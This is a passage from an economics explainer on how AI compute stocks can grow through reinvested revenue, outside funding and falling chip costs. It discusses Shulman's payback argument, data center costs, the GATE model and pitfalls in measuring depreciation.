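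The constant share is also an assumption, and a generous one, because it implies that chip makers can keep substituting cheap cognitive work for power, materials and machines. If they need all of these in fixed proportions and *h* starts at 0.5, half the original cost remains however far *p* falls. A tenfold fall in *p* then cuts *q* by only 45 percent, so r/q falls 5.5-fold. After a hundredfold fall in *p*, r/q falls about 50-fold, compared with 10-fold under a constant share.

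Chip makers also have to pass their savings on, which they may not do while chips are scarce, and AI has to be able to do the cognitive work in question. If no AI system can replace an engineer's judgment, that judgment does not get cheaper when contract reviews do, so *h* should exclude it.

### Robots that build robots

When machines can do everything, including physical work, growth no longer depends on what anything sells for. Trammell gives the simplest version. Robots produce all goods, including more robots, and each can build A robots a year. If society saves a constant share of output and turns it into robots, then

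growth = saving rate × A − depreciation

This is the equation for h = 1, with the saving rate in place of *i* and A in place of a/m. If each robot can build two more a year, and society saves a fifth of output and loses a tenth of its robots each year, the number of robots grows 30 percent a year. If A rises with technology, growth speeds up until A reaches its physical maximum. Trammell thinks that maximum is enormous, because some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.

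The result holds for measured GDP only if preferences are also homothetic. Trammell estimates about a one in three chance that a permanent bottleneck stops real growth from rising more than tenfold. Possible bottlenecks include natural resources, fast transport routes and the human touch.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review several kinds of growth model and find it a robust result that full automation of production would sharply raise growth, even if machines never improved. The value of A is harder to determine. *The AI Industrial Explosion* approaches this question with American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. By adding data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and treating labor as free, one can calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which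 an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. This is a good way to estimate a/m because it covers every industry, but it assumes current production methods and a society that consumes nothing.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that the physical loop will start later and run more slowly than the one in AI software. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but a company that has perfected a humanoid robot will need years to make millions.

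#### Shulman's 300 hours

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, makes a well-known case for fast doubling in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 80,000 Hours interview. An H100 costs about $30,000, and Shulman thinks it can do roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. If AI software used the chip as well as such a person uses a brain, it would earn the price of another chip in 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

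This chip earns $876,000 a year, so r/q in the growth equation is about 29. If its owners reinvested all the revenue, the stock of chips would double every nine days. OpenAI earned about $12,000 per H100-equivalent in 2025, roughly a seventieth of what this chip earns.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that AI work sells at the wage, which holds only while compute is scarce, as the previous section explained. If the price of that work fell to $1 an hour and chips still cost $30,000, a chip would take 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to earn back its price. The 300-hour figure therefore applies only to the start of a boom. Whether the boom continues depends on *q* falling too, so the rest of Shulman's argument, about machines that make machines, matters more.

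Shulman considers what fast expansion would do to the cost of chips. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. On those figures, paying for all that equipment out of one year's sales would require prices up to about 2.4 times as high. With r/q at 29, buyers could easily afford those prices.

For physical production, Shulman compares payback times. Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and with good enough software one could replace several factory workers, so it would pay for itself in well under a year. The best solar panels in sunny places return the energy used to make them in about two thirds of a year. Shulman thinks further progress could cut the doubling time for energy to about a month, even allowing for the new factories. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours, which suggests that this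 is physically possible. These examples show that a/m could be very high one day, but not how long the engineering will take or who will pay for the early rounds.

### What a gigawatt costs and what it earns

For now, AI companies are nowhere near paying for their expansion out of revenue. Estimates of the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity differ, partly because they cover different chips:

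- *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports about $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein, and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia.
- Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware.
- Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives Foxconn's upper figure for data centers with Nvidia's newest chips.

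OpenAI's revenue has been about $10 billion a year per gigawatt. Spending all of it on new capacity would increase capacity by 17 to 29 percent a year before depreciation, but in 2025 OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the extra 1.3 gigawatts cost about $57 billion, nearly three times the company's annualized revenue at the end of the year. Cloud companies and their investors paid much of that, because OpenAI rents much of its compute.

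Epoch AI models the yearly cost of owning and running a gigawatt of compute in the United States at $8.5 billion. This spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment and includes a return for investors, electricity, staff, maintenance and taxes. Revenue of $10 billion covers this cost with $1.5 billion left over, but doesn't also cover the developer's own staff. If computing equipment lasts only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and a gigawatt loses money, while a life of seven years lowers the cost to $7 billion.

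Capital spending has run far ahead of AI revenue. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent in a year, and planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. The full-year plan is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year before.

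Dividing one of these figures by the other would be misleading, because the four companies also build warehouses and ordinary cloud capacity, and sell AI services of their own. Adding cloud revenue to OpenAI's would count OpenAI's payments to cloud companies twice. A cleaner measure for the United States, from Klein's *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026), is business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings. It reached 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter, compared with an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024.

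### Money from outside the loop

Let f be the outside money that arrives each year for every existing unit of compute. The equation becomes

growth of compute = (i × r + f)/q − d

Today f is large. Some of it comes from the same companies' other businesses. Google and Meta, for example, can pay for chips with advertising revenue. That source is shrinking. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the latest twelve months that Fitzgerald covers, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

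Much of the rest depends on revenue that companies expect later. Meta is funding 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. It says its Muse AI needs a lot of compute to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and profitable once sales have grown. Anthropic has expanded even faster than OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

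Companies that expect future revenue can raise more money for compute, but they still need to earn a return on it. A model with forward-looking investors should therefore assume that companies buy compute until the next unit's expected revenue only just covers its cost, instead of spending a fixed share of this year's revenue. Investment then depends on the expected path of r/q and can stop suddenly if expectations change.

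#### The savings of people who buy cheap AI work

When AI work becomes cheaper, its buyers have more money left, and they could lend some of it to AI companies. In the data center example with an elasticity of 0.5, an expansion from 1,000 chips to 10,000 cut buyers' yearly spending from $20 million to $2 million. The $18 million they save each year could buy 450 chips at $40,000 each. But each chip now earns $200 a year, so it would take 200 years to pay for itself, and no sensible saver would fund it.

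As the island example showed, such an expansion is a poor use of resources for society as well. The exception is new compute that brings benefits its owner can't charge for, such as research that other companies copy.

#### State funding

A government might pay for compute because of such benefits or for military reasons, and its spending need not depend on *r*. A fixed budget can't keep compute growing, because replacing old hardware eventually uses all of it. At $44 billion per gigawatt and 30 percent depreciation, $10 billion a year can sustain only about 0.76 gigawatts. For compute to keep growing, the budget has to grow with the economy's total output, or *q* has to fall.

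### How GATE pays for compute

*GATE* (2025) describes a model of the world economy in which the whole of output is available for investment. Epoch AI built it around a loop that resembles the one in this section. Investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and the extra output allows more investment. But nobody in the model sells anything. An imaginary planner divides output between uses so as to give people the most valuable consumption over time, subject to

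consumption + compute + hardware and software research + other capital ≤ total output

The model does not include AI revenue, so revenue cannot be a constraint in it. It also has no prices, wages or interest rates, so a user who wants to know what a unit of compute earns would have to add a market.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. That is more than a thousand times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of that year. The figure is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that value. An earlier announcement by Epoch AI gave a lower figure for compute alone, over 10 percent of world GDP, which was still about 50 times the level at the time.

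Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. They tried reducing the planner's return on research, because companies capture only part of the benefit of what they discover, but this barely changed 2025 investment. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 percent of tasks lowered investment to about 15 percent of world output. They also suggest fear of regulation or taxes, doubts about the cost of automating physical work, and conformism. Another possible reason is that AI companies cannot borrow against wages that they may or may not capture decades from now, a constraint the planner doesn't face because it owns everything.

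The default run also shows the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027. That figure met with disbelief in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model. Potlogea and Ho themselves call it extremely unlikely and offer the model as a guide to broad patterns.

#### Paying more to grow faster

GATE does include one limit that the simple growth equation lacks: rapid expansion makes each new unit dearer, because factories and specialized equipment take time to build. In the notation of this section, its formula multiplies *q* by

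((1 + x)^n − 1) / (nx)

where x is the growth rate of compute before depreciation, times an adjustment period in years, and n is a number that the model sets above 2. With n at 3 and an adjustment period of one year, both chosen for illustration, the multiples are:

| Growth before depreciation | Cost of new compute, compared with very slow growth |
|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1.1 times |
| 50% a year | 1.6 times |
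| 100% a year | 2.3 times |
| 200% a year | 4.3 times |

For Shulman's chip, this cuts growth from 29 times the stock per year to about 3.5 times and raises the doubling time from nine days to about ten weeks. Revenue of $876,000 a year therefore still implies extraordinarily fast growth, even with supply-chain friction this strong, so the important disagreement is about the revenue.

#### What the reviewers said

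Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper, notes that, apart from research spillovers, a planner makes the same choices as a market if markets are complete. In complete markets, people could trade every future risk and income, so companies could finance any project worth its cost. GATE is in that sense the opposite extreme from a loop that runs on current revenue alone, and real financing lies in between. Golub wants the model to include taxes and subsidies on investment, since they could have large effects on timing, and adds that the dangers of AI might mean there is too much AI research rather than too little.

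Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks GATE is better than earlier models at showing how automation earns money that then funds chip factories. "Money" has to mean real output here. But Greenblatt sees a possibly fatal flaw in how GATE treats very capable AI, including whether AI could change how fast factories are built. This objection concerns *h*. In GATE, more output funds more hardware research, which lowers *q*, but AI systems do not directly make factories faster or cheaper to build.

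### Two ways to measure the stock of compute

The price of an H100-equivalent keeps falling, so the measured growth of compute depends on whether a modeller counts units or their value. Suppose an owner has 1,000 units that cost $40,000 each. During the year, 100 fail and the owner spends $20 million on 500 new ones. The price of a unit then drops by 30 percent, to $28,000.

| | Start | End | Change |
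|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted units | 1,000 | 1,400 | +40% |
| Value in consumption goods | $40 million | $39.2 million | −2% |

Both rows are correct. The units determine how much work the compute can do, so they belong in X = aC. The value is the consumption the owner would give up to replace the stock, which matters to a lender or a saver.

Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, built a growth model on this distinction. They measured output and spending in consumption goods but equipment in quality-adjusted units, so that progress in making equipment showed up separately from progress in everything else. (Their q is the number of units that one consumption good buys, so it goes up when equipment gets cheaper.)

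The choice also changes measured growth. If spending on new compute is 1 percent of GDP, and the same money buys 50 percent more units than last year, quality-adjusted investment adds half a percentage point to real growth. Measured in consumption goods, investment has not grown. People are not consuming more yet either; the benefit comes later, if the extra units do work that people want.

The depreciation rate has to match the unit used to measure compute. If compute is measured in quality-adjusted units, depreciation covers only the chips that fail or leave service, which is 10 percent here. If it is measured in consumption goods, depreciation also includes the value chips lose when new ones get cheaper or better. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* stresses that investors need compensation for that loss, so fast progress raises the return they demand. An investor who wants 8 percent interest,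 and expects 10 percent of units to fail and prices to drop 30 percent, needs a unit to earn about 48 percent of its cost this year after running costs. Leaving out the price drop would give 18 percent.

GATE's depreciation rate of 30 percent a year may count some hardware progress twice, once as cheaper new chips and once as the disappearance of old ones. The paper justifies the rate by both physical wear and obsolescence, but the model measures compute in operations per year, and an outdated chip still does as many operations as before. The rate avoids this double counting only if owners actually switch old chips off, perhaps to free up scarce power for new ones.

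### Mistakes that change the growth rate

#### Reinvesting output at old prices

After the tenfold expansion with an elasticity of 0.5, the data center does 100 million reviews. At the old price of $2.00, they would be worth $200 million, and a quarter of that would buy 1,250 chips. Its actual revenue is $2 million, and a quarter of that buys 12 chips. Using an index of real AI output in a model's investment equation overstates investment in the same way. In a planner's model or a robot economy, where the machines that make the output can also make more machines, real output can be the right quantity to reinvest.

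#### Letting revenue fall while the cost of compute stays fixed

If a model has AI automating most cognitive work, it should also lower the cost of chip design and factory engineering. With *h* at 0.9, a hundredfold fall in *p* lowers r/q about 1.6-fold. Holding *q* fixed would lower r/q a hundredfold and wrongly imply that growth had stopped. It is also a mistake to assume that AI automates everything, and so make *q* fall in proportion to *p*, when people still do the construction work and power stays scarce. The safest method is to write *q* as a sum of its inputs, price each one separately, and use the same price of AI work as in the revenue equation.

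#### Counting revenue before running costs

Only what remains after running costs can buy chips. If each unit costs *v* a year to run, and companies reinvest a share *i* of the surplus, then

growth of compute = i × (r − v)/q − d

In the opening example, compute grew by 15 percent a year. Running costs of 0.4 per unit reduce that to 5 percent. If revenue per unit then halves, the surplus after running costs falls from 0.6 to 0.1 per unit, and compute shrinks by 7.5 percent a year. Without running costs, it would still grow by 2.5 percent.

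A data center's running costs are fairly low. The assumptions behind Epoch AI's yearly estimate imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion per gigawatt, and Foxconn's figure for the newest systems is $1.3 billion. A developer also pays for staff and research, so its costs can exceed its revenue. Epoch AI cites a December 2025 projection that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Anthropic considered the projection optimistic. By that measure Anthropic had no surplus to reinvest, but some of its costs were rent for compute, which cloud companies could spend on chips. A model of the whole industry should therefore cancel out the rent that one AI company pays another before it subtracts running costs.
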